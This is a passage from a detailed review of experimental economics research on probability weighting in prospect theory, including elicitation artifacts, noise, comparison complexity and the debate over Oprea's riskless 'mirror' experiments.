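Al-Nowaihi and Dhami changed the weighting function so that it can describe people who ignore small risks. Their composite cumulative prospect theory keeps cumulative weights but joins three pieces of Prelec's two-parameter curve:

w(p) = exp(−β₀(−ln p)^α₀) for probabilities near 0

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α) in the middle

w(p) = exp(−β₁(−ln p)^α₁) for probabilities near 1

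The middle piece has an exponent α below 1, which gives the usual inverse-S shape. The outer pieces have exponents above 1, which reverses the bend. As p approaches zero, w(p)/p shrinks toward zero instead of growing without limit. Near certainty, the curve rises above the diagonal, so people treat very likely events as almost certain.

The pieces must meet, and this fixes the probability at which the first one ends:

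cut-off = exp(−(β / β₀)^(1 / (α₀ − α)))

For example, suppose α is 0.68, β is 1, α₀ is 2, and β₀ is set so that the cut-off is 1%. A 1% chance then has a weight of 0.059, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 has a weight of 0.0017, so both are overweighted, the second only slightly. But a chance of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of about 0.000012, an eighth of its stated probability. The curve crosses the diagonal at about 1 in 1,800. A person with this curve would pay too much for a low deductible but might not insure against a very rare disaster.

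The theory does not require everyone to behave this way. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite evidence that some people focus on a risk's probability and dismiss the risk if the probability is low enough, while others focus on the size of the loss. They think the first group is larger. A mix of the two groups could produce the split bids for insurance.

So far, though, the theory mostly accommodates what researchers already knew. The new curve has six parameters where Prelec's has two, and a mixture also needs the share of people in each group. Researchers can therefore set the threshold below 2% for the households that chose deductibles and above 1% for the people who bid nothing in the laboratory. This flexibility guarantees much of the advantage that al-Nowaihi and Dhami stress, which is that their theory can explain everything the 1992 version can and more.

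The theory also does not easily explain Perfors and Van Dam's results. Below the cut-off, the new curve exaggerates differences between tiny probabilities. In the example above, it gives a risk of 15 in 10,000 nearly 300 times the weight of a risk of 1 in 10,000. The theory therefore predicts a strong preference for the safer option, but most people chose the riskier one. A higher threshold could make both risks negligible, but the theory would then predict that people also ignore the 1-in-1,000 risk, which a slight majority avoided. A mixture of types does not explain the results either, because Perfors and Van Dam assigned people to the two conditions at random, so each should have contained about the same mix.

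Researchers could get real predictions from the theory by measuring each person's threshold in one set of choices and using it to forecast their choices in another. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami assume the same weighting curve for gains and losses, so people who bid nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a loss should also place almost no value on a 1% chance of a prize.

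## Does the way of asking produce the curve?

Researchers have to ask people for prices or choices to find their threshold or the shape of their weighting curve, and the results depend on which they ask for. In Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis, the elicitation method predicted estimates of sensitivity better than any other recorded feature of a study. Some critics argue that a popular method, the price list, can yield an inverse-S curve even when people weight probabilities accurately.

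### Careless answers on a price list

Suppose a researcher uses a price list with sure amounts from $0 to $25 to find out how much people value a 10% chance of $25. Of these people, 80% switch at the expected value, $2.50. The other 20% pay no attention and switch at a random point, so their answers average $12.50. The mean is then

0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50

This mean is 18% of the prize. If value is proportional to money, a 10% chance seems to have a weight of 0.18, almost the same as in the 1992 formula. For a 90% chance, the mean is 0.8 × $22.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $20.50, which gives an apparent weight of 0.82. Both weights appear even though nobody overweighted or underweighted either chance.

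The research blog Data Colada explains this as regression to the mean. Careless, random answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale, while the expected value of an unlikely prize is near the bottom and that of a likely prize is near the top. With losses, such answers produce the other half of the fourfold pattern.

However, a few careless people cannot explain all of the evidence. In the example, the median answer stays at $2.50 unless more than five-ninths of people answer at random. Tversky and Kahneman reported medians, and 22 of their 25 students showed the whole pattern. The apparent weights in the example also lie on a straight line, 0.1 + 0.8p, so they do not reproduce the curve's flattening in the middle.

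Someone who answers at random will value a 10% chance of a prize above a 90% chance about half the time. According to Data Colada, only about 3% of participants in earlier experiments made this kind of error, which suggests that about 6% were answering at random. That many random answers would raise the average weight of a 10% chance only to about 0.12. But people who are just imprecise rarely make such a large error, so the low rate does not rule out that imprecision distorts everyone's answers to a lesser degree.

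Averages can mislead even when every answer is careful. Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, shows that people can appear to weight probabilities when they always follow expected utility theory but their taste for risk varies. Suppose a person's value function is equally likely to have an exponent of 0.5 or 2 on any occasion. A 10% chance of a prize is then worth either 1% or 32% of the prize, which averages 16%. A 90% chance is worth either 81% or 95%, which averages 88%.

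Random answers have a different effect when people make a single choice, such as between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25. Suppose 70% of attentive people would take this gamble, but only 30% would take a 90% chance of $25 over $22.50 for sure. If a fifth of the group chooses at random, the observed shares are 66% and 34%. Random choices move both shares toward 50%, so they reduce a real difference between the two gambles but cannot create one.

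### Stating a price and making a choice

In 2010 William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Lise Vesterlund compared the prices people put on gambles with the choices they made about them. When people said how much they would pay for a gamble, or to avoid one, their answers followed the fourfold pattern. When the same people chose between each gamble and its expected value, their choices were indistinguishable from random. The difference remained when they could review and change their decisions.

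Their choices are hard to reconcile with the 1992 curve. Someone with that curve values a 10% chance of $25 at about $3.70 and should readily choose it over $2.50. But a group's choices could also look random because its members have opposite tastes, or because they have real preferences but choose carelessly.

Other choice experiments gave more mixed results. Students who read the odds in Hertwig and colleagues' 2004 experiment took the unlikely gain more often than the likely one. Data Colada reports a similar result from a recent experiment by George Wu. Only about half of the participants took a 10% chance of a prize, but participants took more risks when gains were unlikely than when they were likely, a difference that random answers cannot explain. People do sometimes choose in a risk-seeking way when the odds are long. In one of the 1979 questions, 72% preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance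 of 5,000 Israeli pounds to 5 pounds for sure, though no real money was at stake.

A price list is a series of choices, yet people answer the same question differently when it is part of a list. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was in a list. They suggest this happens because experimenters usually pay for one randomly chosen row, so a person may treat the whole list as one large lottery. In *Choice lists and 'standard patterns' of risk-taking*, Bouchouicha, Vieider and Wu also found systematic differences between choices in lists and the same choices presented separately.

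O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that such gaps, when found by the usual comparison, cannot show that people lack stable preferences. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer of two lotteries but makes more random errors when stating values than when choosing. Then 75% might choose the safer lottery while only 55% value it more highly, even though everyone's preference is the same in both tasks.

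O'Donoghue and colleagues reexamined 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. In about 70% to 80% of the experiments, more people favored the safer option when choosing than when valuing. But after allowing for noise and for differences between people, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that preferences were stable in 80% to 90% of them.

A more powerful test by O'Donoghue and colleagues gave a different result. They used newer experiments that recorded both choices and valuations for each person, and divided the data into 84 groups. Assuming normally distributed preferences and errors, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groups. People tended to be more cautious in choices when the alternative to a sure amount had two outcomes, and more cautious in valuations when it had three. A general tendency to take more risks when stating a value therefore does not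 explain the results.

### Which amounts and odds people see

The amounts on a price list can matter too. In their 1992 study, Tversky and Kahneman first offered logarithmically spaced sure amounts, each a fixed multiple of the one before. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2020), in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, argue that this spacing produced the fourfold pattern.

Kusev and colleagues asked 240 people in Britain to choose between sure amounts and a chance of winning or losing £400. For a 1% chance of winning, which has an expected value of £4, the logarithmically spaced sure amounts were £1, £2.70, £7.30, £20, £54.20, £147.30 and £400. Five of the seven are above the expected value. For a 99% chance, which has an expected value of £396, only £400 is above it. In a second task, the same people saw evenly spaced amounts centered on the expected value. For the 1% chance,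 these ran from £0.40 to £7.60 in steps of £1.20. People saw one amount at a time. The table shows how often Kusev and colleagues classified people's answers as risk averse.

| | Logarithmic, 1% to 25% chance | Logarithmic, 50% to 99% chance | Even spacing, all chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 31% | 82% | 87% |
| Losses | 68% | 19% | 21% |

People showed the fourfold pattern with logarithmic spacing. With even spacing, they were mostly risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses, whether the probability was low or high.

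But part of the fourfold pattern could come from rounding. Kusev and colleagues took the midpoint between the highest amount a person rejected and the lowest they accepted, then checked whether it was above or below the expected value. Someone who values a 1% chance of £400 at exactly £4, its expected value, rejects £2.70 and accepts £7.30. The midpoint is £5, so this person counts as risk seeking. Across the nine probabilities in the study, someone who valued every gain at its expected value would count as risk averse for one or two of the four low probabilities and four of the five high ones. These proportions are close to the 31% and 82% in the table.

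Even spacing, by contrast, exaggerates small preferences. One of the sure amounts equals the expected value, so someone with the slightest preference for a sure gain counts as risk averse at every probability. The results therefore do not show that people's preferences reversed, but they do count against strong overweighting. Under the 1992 formulas, a 1% chance of £400 is worth about £15, which is more than any of the evenly spaced amounts. A person with that curve would count as risk seeking in both tasks, unless the low amounts on offer also lowered the value they placed on the gamble.

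Rounding is less of a problem for the 1992 study itself, because of its second, finer price list.

The probabilities in an experiment can also affect the curve. In two experiments, one with 481 people and one with 100, weights were further from the stated odds when people saw many different sums but few different probabilities than when they saw few sums but many probabilities. The difference appeared even for lotteries that were the same in both conditions, and it developed gradually as people saw more lotteries.

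Neil Stewart, Stian Reimers and Adam Harris reported in 2015 that they could change the shape of the weighting curve by changing the mix of probabilities people saw. They suggested that people judge a probability by how it ranks among others they have seen. The 1992 study used probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%, which are crowded near the two ends. A 10% chance is higher than two of the other eight (25% of them), and a 90% chance is higher than six (75% of them). Judging by rank alone would therefore produce an inverse-S curve with this set. Later experiments in several laboratories reproduced the effect but cast doubt on this explanation.

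### When the options are hard to compare

In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) offer a more general explanation, in which even attentive people give answers biased toward the middle of a list. They assume that people follow expected utility theory but find some options hard to compare. A choice between $5 and $2.50 is easy because one option is better in every way. A choice between $5 and a 10% chance of $25 is harder because people have to weigh a larger prize against a lower chance of getting it.

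In their model, the ease of a comparison depends on a ratio:

difference in expected utility / distance between the options

The distance is the average gap between the two options' outcomes, matched from best to worst. If value is proportional to money, the best 10% of outcomes in the second choice differ by $25 − $5 = $20, and the other 90% differ by $5. The distance is therefore 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.50. The table shows three comparisons, each with a sure amount $2.50 above the lottery's expected value.

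| Lottery | Sure amount | Distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $25 | $2.75 | 2.95 | 0.85 |
| 10% chance of $25 | $5.00 | 6.50 | 0.38 |
| 50% chance of $25 | $15.00 | 12.50 | 0.20 |

The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is better in every way. As the probability moves toward 50%, the comparison gets harder, even though the difference in value stays the same.

In a single choice, this difficulty causes errors but does not favor either option, so people still choose the better one more than half the time. In a price list, it biases answers toward the middle. Someone with no idea how a lottery compares with the prices could place it anywhere among them, so on average they will place it in the middle. Someone with a rough idea will place it between the middle and the correct answer.

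This pull raises valuations at low probabilities and lowers them at high ones. Comparisons become easy close to 0 and 100%, and the pull disappears. This produces an inverse-S curve without any probability weighting. Unlike carelessness in a minority, the pull can also shift the median.

Shubatt and Yang tested their measure of difficulty on more than a million choices between lotteries, across nearly 10,000 problems. When people faced the same problem twice, they changed their choice about 16% of the time in the easiest problems and nearly 30% in the hardest. Their model explained 72% of the variation in choice rates across problems, compared with 59% for cumulative prospect theory. But the version of prospect theory they tested did not let errors depend on how hard the options were to compare. The comparison shows that difficulty matters for choices, but not that people weight probabilities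 accurately.

### Asking for a chance instead of a sum

If people's answers are drawn toward the middle of the list, changing what the list contains should change the curve. A researcher can ask what chance of $25 is as good as $2.50 for sure, instead of what sum is as good as a 10% chance of $25. The chance a person gives is called a probability equivalent.

Someone who values gambles at their expected value should say 10%. If answers are again pulled toward the middle of the scale, the average may rise to 18%. The researcher will then conclude that an 18% chance has a weight of only 0.10, which looks like underweighting. For $22.50, the average answer may fall from the correct 90% to 82%, so an 82% chance will seem to have a weight of 0.90, and the same pull toward the middle will have produced the opposite curve.

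Probability weighting cannot explain such a reversal. If a person values a 10% chance of $25 at $4, they must also answer 10% when asked what chance of $25 is as good as $4, whatever their weighting curve. John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker built a consistency test on this principle in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985). They noted that people should pass it under any theory of the expected-value type that has no random error, even one that transforms probabilities.

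Shubatt and Yang tested their prediction with 302 people. They randomly assigned some to state certainty equivalents for chances between 3% and 97% of winning $9, $18 or $27, and others to state probability equivalents for sure sums. The certainty equivalents produced the usual inverse-S curve. The probability equivalents produced the reverse, with apparent underweighting of low probabilities and overweighting of high ones. People also reported more uncertainty about their answers when the questions were further from the extremes, where comparisons are easiest.

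In earlier studies, Charles Sprenger and, separately, Paul Feldman and Paul Ferraro found similar inconsistencies. They suggested that people take the option they start with as a reference point and dislike losing relative to it. Someone who starts with a sure sum may then see a gamble as a possible loss. But extra caution alone would not explain why people in Shubatt and Yang's experiment became more cautious about low probabilities and less cautious about high ones.

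In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) had 252 people value the same lotteries in four ways. The lotteries came in pairs, a riskier one and a safer one with the same expected value, such as a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. None of the lotteries offered a sure sum. The table shows whether people valued the riskier or the safer lottery more highly on average.

| What people had to match | 2% or 4% chance of $30, against 20% chance of $3 or $6 | 16% or 18% chance of $30, against 20% chance of $24 or $27 |
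|---|---|---|
| A sum with a 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| A chance of $30 | Safer | Riskier |
| A sum with a 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| A chance of $40 | Safer | Safer |

The four methods gave four different patterns. If people prefer more money and better odds, their ranking of two lotteries should not depend on the method, whether or not they weight probabilities. Whenever two methods gave opposite rankings on average, at least half of the individuals also reversed their own rankings.

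Shubatt and Yang conclude that researchers should be wary of the level of any one valuation. Differences between valuations can still be informative if the tasks are equally difficult. By this standard, certainty equivalents are a poor way to measure the fourfold pattern, but Bernheim and Sprenger's test of rank dependence is still informative. Their evidence against rank dependence is therefore less vulnerable to this problem than the inverse-S curve estimated from the same subjects' certainty equivalents.

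### Bends that the pull does not explain

Some measurements of the weighting curve are hard to explain as a pull toward the middle. In his 2000 study with the trade-off method, Mohammed Abdellaoui measured probability equivalents: the chance of winning a larger sum that people found as good as getting a smaller sum for sure. A pull toward the middle in these answers should have reversed the usual curve, but he still found an inverse-S shape. He worked out each answer from a series of choices instead of asking for a number, which may have weakened the pull.

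Wu and Gonzalez's ladders of single choices are also evidence for a bend. Each rung adds the same chance of the same prize to both options. In Shubatt and Yang's model, this changes neither the difference in expected utility nor the distance between the options, so the share of people who choose each option should stay the same from rung to rung. But Wu and Gonzalez found that it changed in the way an inverse-S curve predicts.

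Noise can affect choices too. Bhatia and Loomes (2017) show that people who follow expected utility theory can appear to weight probabilities if their preferences vary from moment to moment and they also make random errors in responding. They warn against inferring what people prefer simply from what most of them choose.

Allais's problems provide further evidence from choices, but probability weighting is not the only explanation for them. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Risk and Rationality*, tested it against salience theory, which holds that people focus on the situations in which two options' payoffs differ most. One of their examples is a choice between these lotteries, where z is either 2,400 or 0:

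- X: 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of z, 1% chance of nothing
- Y: 34% chance of 2,400, 66% chance of z

Most people choose Y when z is 2,400 and X when z is 0, which is Allais's pattern.

Bruhin and colleagues presented each pair of lotteries in two ways. Either a separate draw decided each lottery, or the payoffs were linked so that both lotteries paid z at the same time. Each lottery's odds were the same in both versions, so a weighting curve predicts the same choices. Salience theory predicts that Allais's pattern will disappear when the payoffs are linked, because people ignore an outcome that both lotteries share.

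Allais's pattern still appeared when the payoffs were linked, but it was more than twice as common when they were separate. Bruhin and colleagues classified 38% of people as following prospect theory, 34% salience theory and 28% expected utility theory. Probability weighting therefore seems to explain part of Allais's pattern, but much of the pattern depends on how people compare the two options.

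### Could noise explain Allais's results?

Many tests of Allais's paradox use the common ratio effect, the regularity on which Prelec built his formula. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, 80% of people chose 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure over an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. Expected utility theory requires a person to choose the smaller prize both times or the larger prize both times.

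Random errors can create a weaker version of this effect. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so if errors stay the same size, they have more influence on the second choice. Under the logit, the choice function that Stott and others used, if 80% of people choose the safer option in the first problem, only about 59% do so in the second. This drop looks like a common ratio effect even though, apart from random errors, everyone follows expected utility theory.

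Christina McGranaghan and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 and proposed using valuations instead of choices. They asked people what sum for sure was as good as a given chance of a prize. They also asked what sum was as good as the prize when the chances of receiving each were reduced in the same proportion. Expected utility theory predicts the same answer to both questions. The answers showed no systematic common ratio effect overall, although individuals differed considerably.

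Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, defend the earlier evidence by pointing out that the objection depends on where the noise comes from. If people's tastes for money fluctuate but they follow expected utility theory at each moment, reducing both chances by the same proportion should not change the share who choose each option. Valuations can also mislead, because in some models with random errors, people who follow expected utility theory can produce almost any pair of average valuations.

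They propose a stricter test that works under many kinds of noise. It requires most people to choose the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second. Under the logit, errors can push a majority toward 50% but not past it. Kahneman and Tversky's result passes this test because 80% chose the safer option in the first problem and only 35% did in the second.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the stricter test to 143 earlier studies and found a common ratio effect in 41% of them and the reverse effect in 7%. By the usual test, which looks only for a drop in the share choosing the safer option, 79% had shown the effect. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own experiments, the stricter test found the effect and its reverse in 10% of cases each.

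This difference may partly reflect the problems that researchers chose. Echenique and Tserenjigmid gave a simulated person an inverse-S curve and tested 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 10.5% produced a common ratio effect, and in all of these the sure sum was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. Earlier researchers mostly used problems of this kind, so they were more likely to find the effect. The earlier results show that the effect exists, but not how often it occurs across a wider range of decisions.

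Even a real common ratio effect need not come from a weighting curve, because people may value certainty for its own sake. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, tested this by asking people what chance of a larger prize, and otherwise nothing, was as good as a gamble between that prize and a smaller one. If people follow expected utility theory, their answer should change linearly with the gamble's probabilities.

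Andreoni and Sprenger found that expected utility theory did well when the gamble was far from certain but failed near certainty for about 40% of subjects. They rejected prospect theory's weighting and favored a direct preference for certainty as the explanation. Their result conflicts with the choices in Wu and Gonzalez's ladders, which showed a bend well away from 0 and 1.

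## Does the curve appear when there is no risk?

If valuations follow an inverse-S curve because lotteries are hard to value, the same curve should appear when people value riskless things that are equally hard to value. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing chance from lotteries and leaving the rest of their description almost unchanged. People valued the riskless versions in nearly the same way. Economists and psychologists have since argued over whether this result shows that the curve reflects mistakes or only that the experiment confused people.

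### One box or all of them

Oprea described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes. In one lottery, 10 boxes contain $25 and 90 are empty. The computer opens one box at random and pays what is inside, so the person has a 10% chance of $25. The deterministic mirror of this lottery has the same boxes, but the computer opens all of them and pays the total divided by 100, so the person gets $250 / 100 = $2.50 for sure.

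This mirror is worth exactly $2.50, whatever a person's taste for risk. Someone who chooses it over a sure $3 loses 50 cents, and so does someone who gives it up for $2. Valuing the mirror above or below $2.50 must therefore be a mistake, whereas valuing a lottery above or below its expected value could reflect a preference.

In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, using price lists that rose in $1 steps. Ten of the lotteries offered a chance of winning or losing $25, with probabilities from 10% to 90%. The other two mixed gains with losses to measure loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. Oprea randomized whether people began with lotteries or mirrors, and did not tell them that the other kind would follow. Everyone received $6, and each person had a 20% chance of also being paid for one of their decisions.

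Both the lotteries and the mirrors produced the usual fourfold pattern. People overvalued 10 full boxes and undervalued 90 when the boxes contained gains, and did the reverse when they contained losses. Departures from expected value were on average 97% as large for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong.

People who showed the pattern in mirrors tended to show it in lotteries too. The correlation between the size of a person's departures in mirrors and in lotteries was 0.62. If the pattern comes from a taste for risk, people should show it in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did. 59% showed it at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries, and 22% showed it in both but more strongly in lotteries. When Oprea asked people how they had decided, 75% said they had used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

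In further versions of the experiment, using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so hard arithmetic does not seem to cause the curve. When people stated a price instead of working through a list, their valuations changed about four times as much as when Oprea removed the risk.

Another version used 113 university students, who had more training and five times the stakes. Their fourfold pattern was weaker in both lotteries and mirrors, and it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. In the main experiment, the pattern in both lotteries and mirrors was stronger among people who decided quickly, gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions or did badly on short reasoning puzzles.

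### What Oprea infers

Oprea reports that people make mistakes when they value mirrors, and that these mistakes tend to be in the direction prospect theory describes. The people who make the largest mistakes with mirrors also depart furthest from expected value with lotteries. Oprea concludes that people use similar shortcuts for both, and that much of the fourfold pattern comes from the difficulty of valuing a lottery rather than from its risk. If so, governments should not treat the extra weight on small risks as something people want.

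Oprea claims that people's valuations of lotteries are unlikely to reveal their tastes for risk reliably, not that people have no such tastes. The 97% figure also does not estimate how much of the pattern in lotteries is a mistake, because mirrors and lotteries may not be equally hard to value. A different presentation could make mirrors much easier. For example, someone told the expected value of a mirror would know exactly what it was worth, but with a lottery they would still have to decide how much they minded the risk. The conclusion about lotteries therefore depends on the correlation between people's answers for mirrors and for lotteries, not on the two patterns being equally strong.

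The mirrors also show that an inverse-S curve can appear without probabilities. People saw only a proportion of full boxes. They took it into account, since on average they valued 90 full boxes far above 10, but they responded to it unevenly, just as people do to stated odds.

### Did people understand the mirrors?

In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu published a critique in which they used Oprea's data to argue that many participants did not understand the task. Simonsohn summarized the critique on Data Colada.

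Before each half of the experiment, people answered four questions about an example with 50 boxes containing $16 and 50 empty ones. The lottery version gives a 50% chance of $16, while the mirror version pays $8 for sure and never $16. Across the experiments, 75% of people got at least one question wrong. Among those who made no errors, the median person valued mirrors at or near their expected value but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

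The critics also counted people who valued a worse prospect more than a better one, such as 10 full boxes more than 90. About 21% did, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the share was still 12.4%, higher than the overall share in any earlier study the critics examined.

Confusion could produce the fourfold pattern in mirrors in two ways. Some people may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries and applied their real risk preferences to them. Others may have answered carelessly, which pulls valuations toward the middle of a price list.

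Carelessness could also explain the correlation. Suppose most people value mirrors correctly, but a few pick random amounts between $0 and $25 throughout the experiment. On average, those few will overvalue 10 full boxes by $10 and undervalue 90 full boxes by $10, whether the boxes form a lottery or a mirror. Across the group, errors with mirrors will then predict departures with lotteries, even if everyone else shows the pattern only when there is risk.

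### Means, medians and training

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, argues that the critics' result depends on their use of medians. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the average valuation of every mirror in the fourfold pattern still departed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three-quarters of individual departures were in that direction. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries was also about as strong in this group as in the full sample. In Oprea's view, the median hides these patterns because a small change in the answers would move it away from expected value.

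Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, replied that this is true only when the data for all the tasks are pooled. The critics had used a separate median for each task, and for most mirrors the median was identical in 150 random resamplings of the data. The average also poorly reflects what people did, since only about 3% of people valued the mirror with 10 full boxes near the average.

The medians show that the typical careful person priced mirrors correctly and lotteries incorrectly, if expected value is the standard. The means show that a sizable minority of careful people mispriced mirrors, mostly in the same direction.

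But random guessing would produce errors in the same direction. Of all the amounts between $0 and $25, 90% are too high for a mirror with 10 full boxes and 75% are too high for one with 25 full boxes. People who picked amounts at random would err in the direction of prospect theory at least three times out of four, which is about what Oprea found. The direction of the errors therefore doesn't show whether people used a systematic shortcut or guessed.

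Oprea does not regard this as a problem, because careless and imprecise answers are among the shortcuts that the mirrors were meant to detect. If they produce the pattern in mirrors, they may also produce it in lotteries. This answers the objection only if people were about as careless in earlier experiments as in this one, and the number of people who preferred plainly worse prospects suggests that they were not. Oprea has not yet answered that evidence in detail. The 2025 reply says that a full assessment of earlier studies would take more time, and calls the matter secondary because the main findings also hold among people who seldom preferred plainly worse prospects.

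Oprea's better answer to the charge that most people misunderstood the mirrors is that the questions were there to train them. People had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and their error rate fell by more than half over the course of the mirror questions. On the last one, errors were slightly less common than on a question unrelated to telling mirrors from lotteries. Only 10% of people gave lottery-like answers to all three mirror questions that could reveal this confusion.

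Two other findings also count against simple confusion. People who valued mirrors first showed the pattern before they had seen any lotteries. And people who made more errors on the questions showed a stronger pattern in both lotteries and mirrors. Mistaking a mirror for a lottery gives nobody a reason to value lotteries differently, so this fits low effort better than a misunderstanding of mirrors alone. The critics' figure of 75% therefore overstates how many people were still confused when they began. But we cannot tell from the training questions how many people later lost track of which task they were doing.

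### Single choices instead of price lists

Two researchers have used mirrors with single choices, where careless answers cannot produce the fourfold pattern, and their results differ. *Decisions Under Uncertainty as Bayesian Inference on Choice Options* (Vieider, 2024) develops a model of imprecise perception that predicts the patterns of prospect theory. According to Oprea, Vieider found that people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Few people in the study preferred a plainly worse option, so the critics' main objection to Oprea's data does not apply to Vieider's.

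George Wu, one of the four critics, found large differences between how people chose with mirrors and with lotteries. In the experiment that showed more risk taking for unlikely gains than for likely ones, people also chose between mirrors and sure amounts. Data Colada reports that their choices about mirrors did not show this difference. The title of Wu's paper, *There is No Smoke with Mirrors when Instructions are Clear*, suggests that unclear instructions caused Oprea's result. If so, we still need to explain why Vieider's participants treated mirrors and lotteries alike even though they rarely made obvious errors.

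In a student thesis, *Complexity and Choice under Risk*, Wendle (2025) kept the risk but made the options more complex by expressing the same sums of money in different numbers of tokens. People found the complex versions harder, but their choices between a lottery and a sure option did not change. This is evidence against a general effect of complexity. However, converting tokens into money is a different kind of difficulty from combining a prize with its probability.

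### Was the pattern ever supposed to be rational?

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding but argues that the mirror results support prospect theory, although many readers took them as evidence against it. Wakker's reason is that Kahneman and Tversky never held that the pattern was rational or that it occurred only under risk.

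In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They also based the theory on general principles of perception, comparing people's responses to money with their responses to brightness, loudness and temperature. They first based the shape of the value function on people's responses to gains and losses that involve no risk. That passage is about the value function rather than the probability weights, but in 1992 they explained both by diminishing sensitivity.

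Wakker also objects to how Oprea uses the word "preference". Economists usually mean whatever a person's choices reveal, including any mistakes, but Oprea means only what would really be best for the person. In Oprea's sense, the claim that the fourfold pattern does not reflect risk preferences repeats what Kahneman and Tversky believed. In the usual sense, the claim is false, because people do choose this way when they face risk. Complexity may explain why they do so, but that would not refute prospect theory, which describes the pattern.

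Oprea's position is closer to this than the dispute suggests. Prospect theory has long been interpreted in two ways, as a description of people's tastes or of the shortcuts they use because lotteries are hard to value. Oprea says in *Reply to Data Colada 124* that the experiment supports the second interpretation. Wakker and Oprea also agree about policy. In 2001 Wakker, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto proposed a way to remove the effects of probability weighting from people's answers to find out what they really wanted.

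Wakker's argument therefore defends the theory as a summary of choices, but it doesn't support economists who treat the curve as a preference people should still hold after reflection. Wakker also thinks the experiment needs more careful versions, and expects mirrors to show the pattern convincingly with the right incentives, instructions and level of complexity. Wu's study was a first attempt to find these conditions, and it failed.

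### Can mirrors identify mistakes?

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* that even if mirrors reliably produced the same pattern as lotteries, people's choices between lotteries would not have to be mistakes. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but no difficulty working out the best option, would choose differently. One method they examine for finding such choices is comparing risky tasks with riskless copies.

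If the same pattern appears in both lotteries and riskless tasks, people may be using one faulty shortcut for both, in which case their choices between lotteries could be improved too. But the pattern could also appear if people make mistakes only when there is no risk. They may mistake the riskless task for a lottery and apply their real preferences about risk. They may know that there is no risk, find the arithmetic tedious, and choose whichever option they would prefer as a lottery. Or they may distrust their own arithmetic and avoid any option that requires it.

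To find out which explanation is right, Bernheim and colleagues ran experiments with more than 4,000 people. They studied caution with small stakes and the common ratio effect, not the fourfold pattern. In a typical choice, one bag of colored tickets paid $14 for sure and another gave a 50% chance of $30. In the riskless version, every ticket in the second bag paid the same amount, written as a calculation that came to $15. The sure amount was $1 above the other option's expected value in about half of the tasks and $1 below it in the rest, so someone who always took the higher expected value would choose the sure amount about half the time.

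People also filled in a table with the probability of drawing each color and the payment for it. In the main experiment, with 999 people, some filled it in after making all their choices. Others filled it in just before each choice, which encouraged them to look closely at the options. In two later experiments, some people saw a reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk.

One of the later experiments, with 1,200 people, closely followed Oprea's format. People received either the value of one ticket or the total of all the tickets divided by 100, and had to do the calculation themselves. The table shows how often people chose the plainly stated sum over the alternative. It also shows the common ratio effect, measured as the drop in the share of people who chose the safer option when both chances were cut to a fifth. For riskless tasks, both figures refer to the corresponding options.

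| Version | Sure sum, risky | Sure sum, riskless | Common ratio effect, risky | Common ratio effect, riskless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% | 17 points | 14 points |
| Table before each choice | 74% | 55% | 15 points | 6 points |
| Reminder of no risk | 77% | 56% | 14 points | 8 points |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% | 14 points | 4 points |
| Oprea's format with reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 points | 2 points |

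With more help recognizing the riskless tasks, people became much less cautious in them, but their choices between lotteries hardly changed. When people filled in the tables before choosing, they described about 12% of the riskless tasks as if they were lotteries. They chose the sure sum in 71% of those tasks, compared with 53% of the other riskless tasks. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that most of the similarity comes from people mistaking one kind of task for the other. They also find some support for the two other explanations in which only the riskless choices are mistakes.

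### Testing Oprea's replies

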